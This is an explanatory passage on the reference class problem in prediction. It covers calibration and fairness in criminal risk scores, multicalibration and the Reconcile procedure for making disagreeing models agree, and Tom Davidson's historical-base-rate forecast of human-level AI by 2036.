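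Hu's reply is persuasive about the individual driver. But a society can still have good reasons to check for injustice to some groups first, and race is an obvious choice in American courts. Those reasons do not make race the best evidence about a particular defendant.

Whoever chooses the groups also needs to justify the choice, because a convenient one can make a test meaningless. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of an insurer that sets premiums by age alone. Men and women of the same age automatically pay the same, so the insurer passes any test that compares them. The average premiums for all men and all women, however, are equal only if the two groups have similar ages.

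### Other measures have the same problem

Hu extends her argument to any group statistic that is supposed to show fairness to individuals. Eva proposes base rate tracking, a standard that requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates. He argues that if white and Black loan applicants default equally often, it would be unfair to treat the white applicants as much safer. Hu shares the intuition, but points out that it relies on the groups' default rates to judge how particular applicants should be treated, which again assumes that race is the right reference class.

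The objection also applies to ProPublica's error rates. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent had a medium or high rating, but they did not all have a 45 percent chance of getting one. ProPublica found that age predicted ratings more strongly than race did, so the chance was probably well above 45 percent for a 20-year-old Black man and well below it for a 50-year-old.

Correcting a score for one group can also turn one kind of unfairness into another. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, and prove that for any two groups,

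miscalibration + imbalance = Brier score × difference in group share.

Miscalibration is the average gap between the groups' reoffending rates at the same score. Imbalance is the average gap between the groups' scores among people with the same outcome. Both averages give more weight to scores or outcomes that are common and include many people from each group. The last term is the share of reoffenders who belong to one group minus the share of non-reoffenders who belong to it.

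In the example with 2,000 defendants, the young make up 69 percent of those who reoffend and 37.5 percent of those who don't, a difference of 0.3125. Giving everyone a score of 0.4 produces a Brier score of 0.24, and multiplying that by the difference gives a total of 0.075. All of it is miscalibration, since everyone has the same score. If we instead give young defendants 0.55 and older ones 0.25, the Brier score falls to 0.2175 and the total to 0.068, all of it now imbalance. Young people who never reoffend score 30 points higher than older people who never reoffend, which is ProPublica's complaint with age in place of race. The total fell by less than a tenth, and only because the scores became more accurate.

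### What calibration by race still secures

Hu's objection has had little published discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* presents it alongside Hedden's view but doesn't answer it. Elzayn and Goldin repeat the usual defence of calibration, that without it two people with the same predicted risk have different true risks depending on their group. They also give a more practical reason for calibration, which Hu's argument leaves largely intact. If scores are miscalibrated by race, a judge who wants accurate predictions has an incentive to take race into account.

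Calibration by race removes the incentive to consider race for a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race, but the incentive may return once the judge knows more. In Hu's invented example, a score of 8 is calibrated by race, by age and by every combination of the two, but not by sex. Emily, a white woman of 20 with that score, has a risk of 80 percent if we classify her by race or age, 67.5 percent if we classify her by sex, and 70 percent if we use all three. Among women of 35 with the same score, 80 percent of the Black women reoffend and 60 percent of the white women do, so a judge who knew their age and sex would have a reason to consider race.

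Calibration by race does not rule out obvious racial discrimination. In the example, Black and white defendants reoffend at identical rates at every age. If the county used age to score Black defendants but ignored it for white ones, young Black defendants would get 0.55, older Black defendants 0.25 and all white defendants 0.4. Every score would be calibrated within each race that receives it, but if the county jailed everyone above 0.5, it would jail 500 young Black people and no white people. Hedden accepts that calibration is not sufficient for fairness.

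Calibration by group is also fairly easy to achieve. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, show that in many settings a model trained only for accuracy ends up calibrated by group. A vendor who reports that a score is calibrated by race may therefore have shown little more than that it fits the data well. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because failure means that the score systematically overestimates the risk of one race relative to another. Calibration by race is thus a sensible minimum requirement for a tool like COMPAS.

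To make a score more accurate for individuals, its makers have to use more of the facts that distinguish one person from another. Roth and Tolbert suggest calibrating over many overlapping groups, but Hu points out that this gives scores a common meaning only to the extent that it solves the reference class problem. Hellman recommends letting tools use race and sex to determine which other facts are relevant. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. She argues that American law often allows this, though many developers believe it is forbidden. In 2016, Northpointe already offered part of this remedy, a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

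## Reconcile: a procedure that makes two disagreeing models agree

A risk score that is right on average for Black and white defendants can still be wrong for the young, for women or for young women. In 2018 the computer scientists Ursula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed multicalibration, which requires a model's predictions to match the observed frequencies, up to a small error, in every group in a collection. The collection can include a great many groups, and they may overlap. Multicalibration removes the need to pick a single reference class for each person, but two multicalibrated models can still disagree about the same people. A later procedure called Reconcile uses the same kind of correction as multicalibration to bring such models' predictions closer together.

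### Checking every group on a list

To multicalibrate a model, we list the groups and choose a tolerance, say one percentage point. We compare the model's average prediction in each group with the share of that group who had the outcome. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, we shift every prediction in the group by the gap to close it, then check all the groups again.

The hospital from the first section had 10,000 patients and predicted a 5 percent chance of return for each. The table shows the average prediction in three groups after each correction.

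| Correction | All patients | Over 70 | Diabetic | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.04750 |
| Raise the over-70s by 15 points | 6.5% | 20.0% | 5.1% | 0.04525 |
| Raise the diabetics by 4.9 points | 6.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0.04513 |
| Lower everyone by 1.7 points | 5.0% | 18.3% | 8.3% | 0.04483 |
| *Actual return rate* | *5%* | *20%* | *10%* | |

Correcting the predictions for one group can make those for another less accurate. The third correction fixed the average for the whole hospital but made the predictions for the over-70s and the diabetics too low again. Two more corrections, of 1.7 points each, brought all three groups within the tolerance. With thousands of overlapping groups, it is less obvious that the process ends.

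The procedure must end because every correction lowers the Brier score. Suppose a group contains a share m of the population, and its predictions are too low by d on average. Adding d to a prediction f changes the squared error from (f − y)² to (f + d − y)², where y is the outcome. The error falls by 2d(y − f) − d². Over the group, y − f averages d, so the average fall is 2d² − d² = d², and the Brier score for the whole population falls by m × d². For the over-70s, that is 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225, as in the table.

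The Brier score cannot go below zero, which limits the number of corrections. If every group contains at least 5 percent of patients and we correct only gaps of more than one percentage point, each correction lowers the score by more than 0.05 × 0.01² = 0.000005. The score in the example starts at 0.0475, so there can be at most 9,500 corrections, and the example took five.

The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups need about twice as much as a thousand, other things being equal. Small groups require more data, since we need enough of their members to measure a rate. Multicalibration is more practical than Salmon's demand for a fully homogeneous class, because it covers only the groups on the list.

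The table checks only averages, a weaker condition called multiaccuracy. A model could pass by predicting too high for half of the diabetics and too low for the other half. Full multicalibration also checks groups defined partly by the model's own predictions, such as all diabetics with a prediction of 0.2.

In 2021 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues generalised multicalibration to outcome indistinguishability. This compares patients' real records with copies in which the outcomes are simulated from the model's predictions, so that a patient with a prediction of 0.2 returns with probability 0.2. If the model is good, the two sets of records should be hard to tell apart. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains multicalibration in these terms. A model is multicalibrated if no test can tell the two sets apart, up to a small error, using only the prediction, the outcome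 and whether the patient belongs to a given group on the list. Stronger versions of outcome indistinguishability also allow tests that use information about how the model works.

### The problem for one patient and the problem at scale

More than one model can satisfy multicalibration. The average predictions of the linear and logistic regressions from the first section both exactly match the actual return rates for patients overall, for the over-70s and for the diabetics, because both fitting methods guarantee this for any yes-or-no attribute they use. But for Alice, a diabetic over 70, they predict a 27 and a 47 percent chance of returning.

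Roth and Tolbert call Alice's situation the individual reference class problem. They distinguish it from the reference class problem at scale, in which two models are consistent with every reference class we have checked, but their predictions differ by more than some small number ε, such as 0.05, for at least a share ε of the population.

The two regressions disagree noticeably about only four patients in 10,000, so a hospital deciding which patients should get home visits from a nurse could use either one and send nurses to almost the same people. If two models disagreed about a fifth of the patients, the choice between them would matter to hundreds or thousands of people.

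Roth and Tolbert argue that when two models disagree about many people, those people form a new reference class that is large enough to show that at least one of the models is wrong. They conclude that uncertainty about each patient does not add up to widespread uncertainty about which model to use.

### How Reconcile works

Roth, Tolbert and the philosopher Scott Weinstein turned this idea into a procedure in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. It takes two models and a set of records that neither model has learned from. The user chooses ε, the largest difference between two predictions that still counts as agreement, and α, the share of people about whom the models may go on disagreeing. The procedure then runs as follows:

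1. Find everyone whose two predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of the population.
2. Split them into those with a higher prediction from the first model and those with a higher prediction from the second.
3. For each model in each of these groups, compare the average prediction with the actual rate, and multiply the square of the gap by the group's share of the population.
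4. Take the model and group with the largest result, shift that model's predictions in that group by the gap, and go back to step 1.

Suppose two models disagree about 200 of 1,000 patients. The first gives each of the 200 a 0.2 chance of returning, and the second gives 0.5. Of the 200, 80 returned, or 40 percent. The first model is too low by 0.2, and since these patients are a fifth of the total, correcting it would lower its Brier score by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. The second is too high by 0.1, and correcting it would lower its score by only 0.002. Reconcile therefore moves the first model's predictions for these 200 patients to 0.4.

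The models now give 0.4 and 0.5. If ε is 0.2, that counts as agreement and the procedure stops. If ε is 0.05, the procedure then lowers the second model's prediction to 0.4 as well. If the first model's predictions for these patients had ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, they would now range from 0.3 to 0.5, so the correction preserves the differences it predicted between patients.

The split in step 2 prevents disagreements from cancelling out. If the first model's predictions were higher for half of the patients and the second's were higher for the other half, both models could have the same average overall, and that average could be correct. Within each half, one model's predictions all exceed the other's by more than ε, so their averages also differ by more than ε.

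This also proves that the procedure ends. If the models disagree about a share α of people, at least one of the two halves contains a share of α/2 or more. The models' average predictions in that half differ by more than ε, so at least one of them misses the actual rate by more than ε/2. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8. The procedure rounds each correction, which can remove up to half of this gain, so the guaranteed reduction is αε²/16.

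If the models start with Brier scores B₁ and B₂, the number of corrections T therefore satisfies

T ≤ (B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²).

The theorem also guarantees that neither model's Brier score gets worse and that the final models disagree on less than a fraction α of the population. These guarantees hold exactly for the records the procedure uses and approximately for new people from the same population, with an error that shrinks as the number of records grows.

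The conclusion sounds like a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two people cannot agree to disagree if they start with the same beliefs and each know what the other now believes, even if they have seen different evidence. Reconcile applies to people who share evidence but not starting beliefs. If they accept the same records, they must either bring their models together or keep a model after seeing how to improve it.

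### How this fits with equally accurate models

The theorem is consistent with the studies in which dozens of equally accurate models disagreed about the same prisoners, because those studies compared models of a fixed type, such as points tables. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein point out that a corrected model need not belong to the original type, so it may be impossible to find a better points table even when a better model of another type is easy to find.

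That is a drawback for a prison service. After several corrections, a prisoner's score would depend on what both original models predicted at each stage, so staff could no longer work it out from one table. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* suggests fitting a simple, readable model to the reconciled predictions afterwards. This would help, but the simple model would only approximate those predictions, and two teams could again fit different models.

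Reconcile also weakens Roth and Tolbert's objection to Buchholz that equally accurate neural networks often disagree. Buchholz could reply that one should reconcile the networks first. That would remove most of the disagreement, though it would not show that the networks had found the right class for each person.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein propose using the method to let people challenge a model. They would attach fresh records to the model, and anyone could name a group for which they think its predictions are wrong. If the group and the error are both large enough, the model has to change. The same records can be used for a very large number of challenges, because each successful one lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero. A defence lawyer could use this to show that a risk score is too high for older women as a group, but not that it is too high for one particular woman.

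### How much data it needs

Roth and Tolbert consider two models that start with Brier scores of at most 0.1. They estimate that Reconcile needs about 0.1/0.05³ = 800 rounds and about 34,000 records to bring the models' predictions within 0.05 of each other for 95 percent of people, with 95 percent confidence that the procedure succeeds. They describe that as reasonable for any large-scale prediction problem, and it is far less data than modern neural networks are trained on.

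These figures show how the requirements grow, but they leave out large constant factors. With the theorem's constant included, the limit is 0.2 × 16/0.05³ = 25,600 rounds. The original paper also gives a formula for the number of records that includes every constant. When α and ε are both 0.05, it takes roughly a billion records to guarantee agreement on 90 percent of people. Both limits are for the worst case, so they are a poor guide to what a typical pair of models needs.

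The requirement does not depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein say it would be the same even if the records included the position of every molecule in a patient's body. This is because Reconcile only measures rates in large groups. For the same reason, it cannot check whether a model has used the details about Alice correctly.

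### Tests on real records

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested Reconcile on data about reoffending, income, credit, crime rates, moving house and commuting. They used 60 percent of each dataset to train models, 20 percent to reconcile them and 20 percent to test the results. They made pairs of models by training with different methods on the same data, or with the same method on separate sets of people or separate sets of features. The two models in each pair had Brier scores within 0.05 of each other but gave predictions more than 0.2 apart for at least 5 percent of people.

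Reconcile finished in one to seven rounds in all 4,517 runs, while the theorem's upper limit ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds. The models became more accurate on every dataset, and the measured disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases.

Behzad and colleagues set ε at 0.2, so two models with zero disagreement can still lead to different decisions about the same person. Predictions of 0.3 and 0.5 count as agreement, for example, but a cut-off at 0.4 would put them on opposite sides. In 2024 Ally Du, Dung Daniel Ngo and Zhiwei Steven Wu published an extension of Reconcile that makes the models agree on the best decision for each person as well as on the prediction.

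Some of the corrections also relied on very little data. The German credit dataset has only 1,000 people, which leaves 200 for reconciling. A disagreement about 5 percent of those 200 involves ten people, too few to measure a rate to within ten percentage points.

### Is it better than taking an average?

A simpler way to deal with disagreement is to combine the models' predictions without changing the models. To compare the two approaches, Behzad and colleagues extended Reconcile to larger sets of models. They reconciled two models, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third model, and so on. On average, the final model's Brier score was 0.032 lower than that of a majority vote and 0.012 lower than that of a model picked at random.

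Majority voting is a weak baseline, however, because a vote gives only a yes or a no, and the Brier score heavily penalises confident answers that are wrong. Averaging the models' probabilities would have been a fairer comparison, but Behzad and colleagues used averaging only on their one regression task, predicting rates of violent crime in 1,994 American communities. Averaging did better than Reconcile on that task by 0.130, which is more than any of Reconcile's gains.

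They suggest that a correction may overshoot when the outcome is a continuous quantity. Overshooting can happen for a single community, but it does not explain the result. The proof that each correction lowers the squared error holds for any numerical outcome, so the total error on the records used for reconciling cannot have risen by more than rounding allows. A more likely explanation is that corrections based on about 400 communities were a poor fit for the 400 or so in the test set.

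*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* compares an adapted version of Reconcile with simple averaging on four yes-or-no tasks. Parian Haghighat, Hadis Anahideh and Cynthia Rudin trained 25 models for each task. They began with the pairs that disagreed most, moved the worse model towards both the actual outcomes and the average of all 25 models, and kept a correction only if it improved accuracy on records they had set aside. With these changes, the share of predictions that differed by more than 0.05 fell by 91 to 99.8 percent. The accuracy of the combined prediction ranged from 0.7 percent lower than simple averaging to 2.6 percent higher.

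Someone who only wants accurate predictions therefore has little reason to prefer Reconcile to an average. It has a clearer advantage when some of the models are bad. Behzad and colleagues replaced their models one by one with models that guessed at random. Two or three of these made a majority vote much worse, but Reconcile still predicted well as long as one good model remained. It checks every model against outcomes, so it overrides a bad model's predictions instead of giving them equal weight.

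### The order of reconciliation

With more than two models, the result depends on the order in which we reconcile them. On census data about income, Behzad and colleagues got a final squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. On the COMPAS data, the order also affected how much the models still disagreed afterwards. The gap between the highest and lowest predictions for a person, averaged over everyone, differed by more than 0.1 between some orders.

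This brings back some of the arbitrariness that Reconcile was meant to remove. Two courts could start with the same models and records, reconcile the models in different orders, and give a defendant different scores. They could then reconcile their two final models, but a third court could have a different one. Starting with the pairs that disagree most, as Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin do, at least replaces an accidental order with a rule.

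*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) studies when models trained on separate samples from the same population will mostly agree without a procedure like Reconcile. If training could ensure such agreement, there would be less to reconcile and the order would matter less.

### Which records to use

Reconcile assumes that both sides accept the same records, and that the records represent the people the models will make predictions about. In Catalonia, prisoners released between 2010 and 2014 reoffended far more often than those released in 2019. Two models reconciled on the older releases would agree on the rates from those years, so their predictions for a prisoner released in 2019 could be close to each other and both much too high.

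The same difficulty arises when models come from different sources. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes three scores that doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease. Guidelines recommend aspirin for patients at high risk but not for those at low risk. For at least 60 percent of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. The scores agreed more often about men than about women.

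Chang and colleagues suggest using Reconcile for such conflicts and for conflicting estimates of how much a treatment helps different kinds of patient. Behzad and colleagues later tried it on estimates of treatment effects in two datasets, where it took between one and 18 rounds and again removed nearly all the measured disagreement. But researchers derived the three heart scores from different groups of patients. Before reconciling the scores, doctors have to choose a reference class by deciding whose records to check them against.

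### Errors that two models share

Reconcile never changes a prediction on which the models already agree. If both models predict 5 percent for diabetics and the actual rate is 10 percent, Reconcile won't correct the mistake. Multicalibration would find it if someone had put diabetics on the list of groups to check, so it makes sense to use the two methods together.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin address shared errors by comparing each prediction with the outcomes of the most similar people in their records and correcting it if it is consistently too high or too low. By their measure, this reduced errors more than reconciling alone did. But that measure, the average absolute difference between a prediction and the outcomes of 30 similar people, favors exaggerated predictions. If 40 percent of those people had the outcome, a prediction of 0.4 gives an average difference of 0.48, while a prediction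 of zero gives a better score of 0.40. Majority voting, which exaggerates most, got the best result on all four tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence that their correction works, although the need for one is clear.

They also try treating outcomes that most of the models got badly wrong as data errors, and changing them before retraining. This may be reasonable when records are unreliable, but with prisoners it would mean recording that a man who unexpectedly reoffended had not.

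### Small groups and single patients

Even a successful run leaves some people with two different predictions. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the last 1 percent of people on whom the models disagree. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability, but argue that so few people are in his position that a panel of experts could examine each case, or the authorities could use whichever prediction is better for the person. Giving 1 percent of people the benefit of the doubt is a much smaller concession than giving it to the 30 percent of Catalan prisoners whose predictions were in dispute.

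That answer is less satisfying if the remaining cases all belong to one group. With α at 5 percent, Reconcile could leave the models disagreeing about 499 of the hospital's 10,000 patients, and all 499 could be among its 500 diabetics. In general, two reconciled models' average predictions for a group can still differ by up to α/s + ε, where s is the group's share of the population. If α and ε are both 0.05, the difference can be as large as 15 percentage points for a group containing half of the patients and 55 points for the over-70s, who are a tenth of them.

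Behzad and colleagues think it unlikely that the remaining disagreements would be concentrated in one group. To test how Reconcile treats minorities, they took two models and replaced one model's predictions for the second-largest racial group with random numbers. After the two models were reconciled, the altered one was almost as accurate for that group as the other. Their mathematical guarantee, however, covers only groups that make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population, which is 97 percent at the settings used in their tests.

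The procedure changes nothing for Alice, since the linear and logistic models disagree about only her and three other patients, a share far below any practical value of α. Lowering α would not help, because one return among four patients is compatible with a return rate of either 27 or 47 percent.

Collecting records of a thousand more patients like Alice would make the two models agree, but it would not show that the rate they agreed on was her own probability. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50 percent chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random in advance, so each day's chance is either zero or 100 percent. The weather records would look the same in both worlds, and two forecasters who knew only the date could agree on 50 percent in either. They would have reason to change their forecasts only if someone else began to predict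 the rain more accurately.

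## The chance of human-level AI by 2036: a forecast built from historical comparison classes

Reconcile needs large groups of past cases, but a forecast of human-level AI has none, because the event would be the first of its kind. Tom Davidson nevertheless tried to base a forecast on history in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

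Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do in 2021. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that nobody has built AGI yet. His forecast is therefore an outside view, based on the record of similar cases, whereas an inside view would reason from the details of AI itself, such as what current systems can do.

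### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that, before any observations, every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

For AGI, each year is a trial and every trial so far has failed. For a given p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N, and the average of this over all values of p is 1/(N + 1). The chance of one more failure after N failures is therefore

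[1/(N + 2)] / [1/(N + 1)] = (N + 1)/(N + 2).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, each a year without AGI. The chance that the next 16 years would also pass without AGI was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 20 percent.

Davidson rejected this answer because the rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success. In 1956, with one-year trials, it would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91 percent, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly trials.

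### The four inputs

Davidson kept the series of trials but replaced Laplace's assumptions with four inputs that the forecaster has to choose:

- The first-trial probability, 1/X, is the chance that the first trial succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly failures lower that chance. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is 1/(X + n/v).
- The start date determines when we begin counting failures.
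- The definition of a trial determines what we count, such as years or amounts of research.

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2 and v is 1. If we keep one virtual success and yearly trials from 1956, the chance of failure after n failures is (X + n − 1)/(X + n). When we multiply this over the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, almost everything cancels and leaves (X + 63)/(X + 79). The chance of success is therefore

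16/(X + 79).

This gives about 20 percent when X is 2, 9 percent when X is 100, 4 percent when X is 300 and 1.5 percent when X is 1,000. Of the four inputs, the first-trial probability affects the result most.

The formula also shows that decades of failure can be weak evidence. If X is 300, 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. With one virtual success, the cumulative chance of success reaches 50 percent after X − 1 trials. A forecast of 1 percent by 2036 requires an X of about 1,500, so anyone who makes that forecast should have thought in 1956 that AGI had a 50 percent chance of taking more than about 1,500 years.

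The number of virtual successes matters less within the range Davidson thought reasonable, 0.5 to 1. If X is 300, going from 1 to 0.5 lowers the forecast from 4.2 to 3.6 percent. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, suggested that this number should depend on AGI's reference classes. We should use more virtual successes if AGI clearly belongs to one class of projects that were all about equally hard, because we could then be confident of its difficulty, and fewer if it belongs to several classes that differ in difficulty.

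The effect of a very early start date depends on how the years are weighted. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Starting then lowers the forecast for X = 300 to 0.2 percent if a year in prehistory counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson instead weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, all the years before 1956 amounted to only about 139 trials, and the forecast was 3 percent.

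### What the historical classes implied

Davidson looked at four classes of past or current projects to choose X. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above for each of his values.

| Class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
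| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Below 9%, perhaps below 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson considered the ambitious technologies the most informative class. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. If 75 years were also the median for AGI, X would be 76 and the forecast about 10 percent. But the list leaves out fields that never reached their goals, much as the customs records in the Shonubi case left out couriers who got through. For his cautious estimate, he allowed for this by assuming only a 25 percent chance of success within 100 years, which makes X about 300 and the forecast 4 percent. He had no data on failed fields with which to estimate how large the correction should be.

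Davidson checked the method against the technologies under development in 2020. If ten fields were each trying to build something transformative, and each had a 1/50 chance of succeeding each year, we should expect two successes a decade. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5, so he concluded that the first-trial probability should be lower.

He assumed that two technologies in history had transformed society and that faster technological progress made another more likely. AGI is only one possible technology of this kind, so its chance must be lower than the chance that at least one is developed. He noted that perhaps no past technology had as large an effect as AGI would have.

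The figure for mathematics came from the research group AI Impacts, which studied how long well-known conjectures stayed unsolved. Davidson thought these were the best data of the four but the least relevant, since solving a conjecture is probably not much like developing AGI. Venn's advice to use the narrowest class with enough members is little help here, because the class with the best statistics does not closely resemble AGI development.

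Davidson put the first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three would lower the forecast from 4 percent to 1.6 percent or raise it to 9 percent.

Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality, and the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation. Davidson did not work out what these would imply, but two examples from the last class show how much the forecast could vary. About a century passed between Charles Babbage's designs for a computer and Alan Turing's work, and more than 2,000 years between ancient Greek ideas of flight and the Wright brothers. If we use these as the median time to AGI, the forecast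 is 9 percent with the computing example and under 1 percent with the flight example. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the method from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, also warns that the choice of classes makes a very large difference.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year may be the wrong unit for comparing AI with other fields, because some fields grow much faster than others. So Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as it would with calendar years as trials.

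He estimated that AI research was growing at about 11 percent a year. At that rate, each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as 160 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With X at 300, the chance of success is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8 percent. Published estimates of the growth rate ranged from 3 to 21 percent, which would give forecasts from 3 to 11 percent.

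Davidson's third definition was a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. To compare this with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, over seven years. Total research time had roughly doubled over the same period, so he counted five doublings of computing power as equal to one doubling of research.

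He expected computing power to become 100 times cheaper by 2036. The forecast was 7 percent if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13 percent if it cost $100 billion. He also tried basing the first-trial probability on rough estimates of the computation in a human brain up to the age of 30, or in all animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. One version counted failures only after AI systems had used as much computation as a brain does in two weeks. This happened shortly before 2020, so there were hardly any failures to count. Averaging these approaches gave 15 percent.

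| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his final forecast, Davidson gave each definition a weight of 30 percent and put the remaining 10 percent on AGI being impossible. These weights give an average of 0.3 × (4 + 8 + 15), or about 8 percent. He then shifted weight away from the versions that had given AGI a high chance of arriving before 2021, which lowered the result to 7.5 percent.

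The range of 1 to 18 percent reflects different assumptions, not sampling error. He got the low figure by combining a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 with no weight on computing power and a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible. The high figure combines a first-trial probability of 1/100 with fast growth and mostly late start dates. He chose the weights by intuition, described the judgments behind the forecast as "highly subjective", and said others using the method would get different results.

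### Objections and replies

The forecast treats inventing AGI as a series of trials with a constant chance of success, which Davidson accepted is unrealistic. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, just as nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, because too many earlier steps were missing. But he argued that the assumption makes little difference to the result. He tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, and kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25 percent. Requiring two achievements raised the forecast from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9 percent, because success became less likely in the early decades and more likely later.

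This reply is good but limited, because these models include no assumption about how many of the achievements are still missing. Suppose we knew that three were missing, that they were independent, and that each had a 20 percent chance by 2036 under Laplace's rule. The chance of all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Knowledge of the field's progress can therefore affect the forecast far more than the model's structure, and Davidson deliberately excluded that knowledge.

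The first trial's chance of success depends on how long a trial is, and that length is arbitrary. Davidson therefore started from a longer period. If we think a field like AI has a 25 percent chance of success in its first 100 years, the first-trial probability is about 1/300 for yearly trials and 1/3,600 for monthly ones. Both give a 4.2 percent chance by 2036, so the length of a trial no longer matters. The reference classes are needed to estimate the 25 percent.

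Davidson said less about the objection that there are too few comparable cases. He hoped that several weak arguments from different classes would together narrow down the answer. This works if their errors are independent, but Davidson chose and interpreted all four classes himself, knowing that 64 years of research had not produced AGI.

He also considered whether the method would give too high a chance to absurd events, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone. He replied that all the inputs would be different, because no serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people searched for centuries without success, and it is much more likely than AGI to be impossible. He conceded that the method might not distinguish between goals that differ only slightly, because the classes are too vague. For example, it could give a somewhat easier version of AGI the same forecast as a harder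 one.

A single forecast for 2036 cannot show whether the method is calibrated. Davidson suggested, as future research, applying the method to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how many arrived when predicted. This would be the most useful test, but whoever compiled the list would have to avoid being influenced by which technologies succeeded.

### How other methods compared

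Epoch AI later compared Davidson's forecast with others, most of them from 2022. Some were about AGI and others about "transformative AI", so their dates do not all refer to the same event.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Rate of important discoveries in AI | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
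| Computation in brains and evolution ("bio anchors") | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| AI Impacts survey of 738 AI researchers | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |

The first three forecasts in the table take an outside view. They use different kinds of history, but all put the chance of success by 2100 at 15 to 21 percent. The bio anchors model takes an inside view, estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when someone could afford it. Its figure for 2030 is close to Davidson's, but its figure for 2050 is four times as high. Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to the large probability the outside-view models give to AI taking centuries.

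Epoch AI's staff also rated how much they trusted each model. On average they gave half the weight to bio anchors and 28 percent to Davidson's model, though one person gave Davidson's model 50 percent and another only 8 percent. Combining the models with the average weights produced a median of 2089. The forecasts that people made by judgment, without an explicit model, had a combined median of 2045. Epoch AI thought most of these people were probably reasoning from recent progress in AI rather than historical base rates.

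### Forecasts in late 2026

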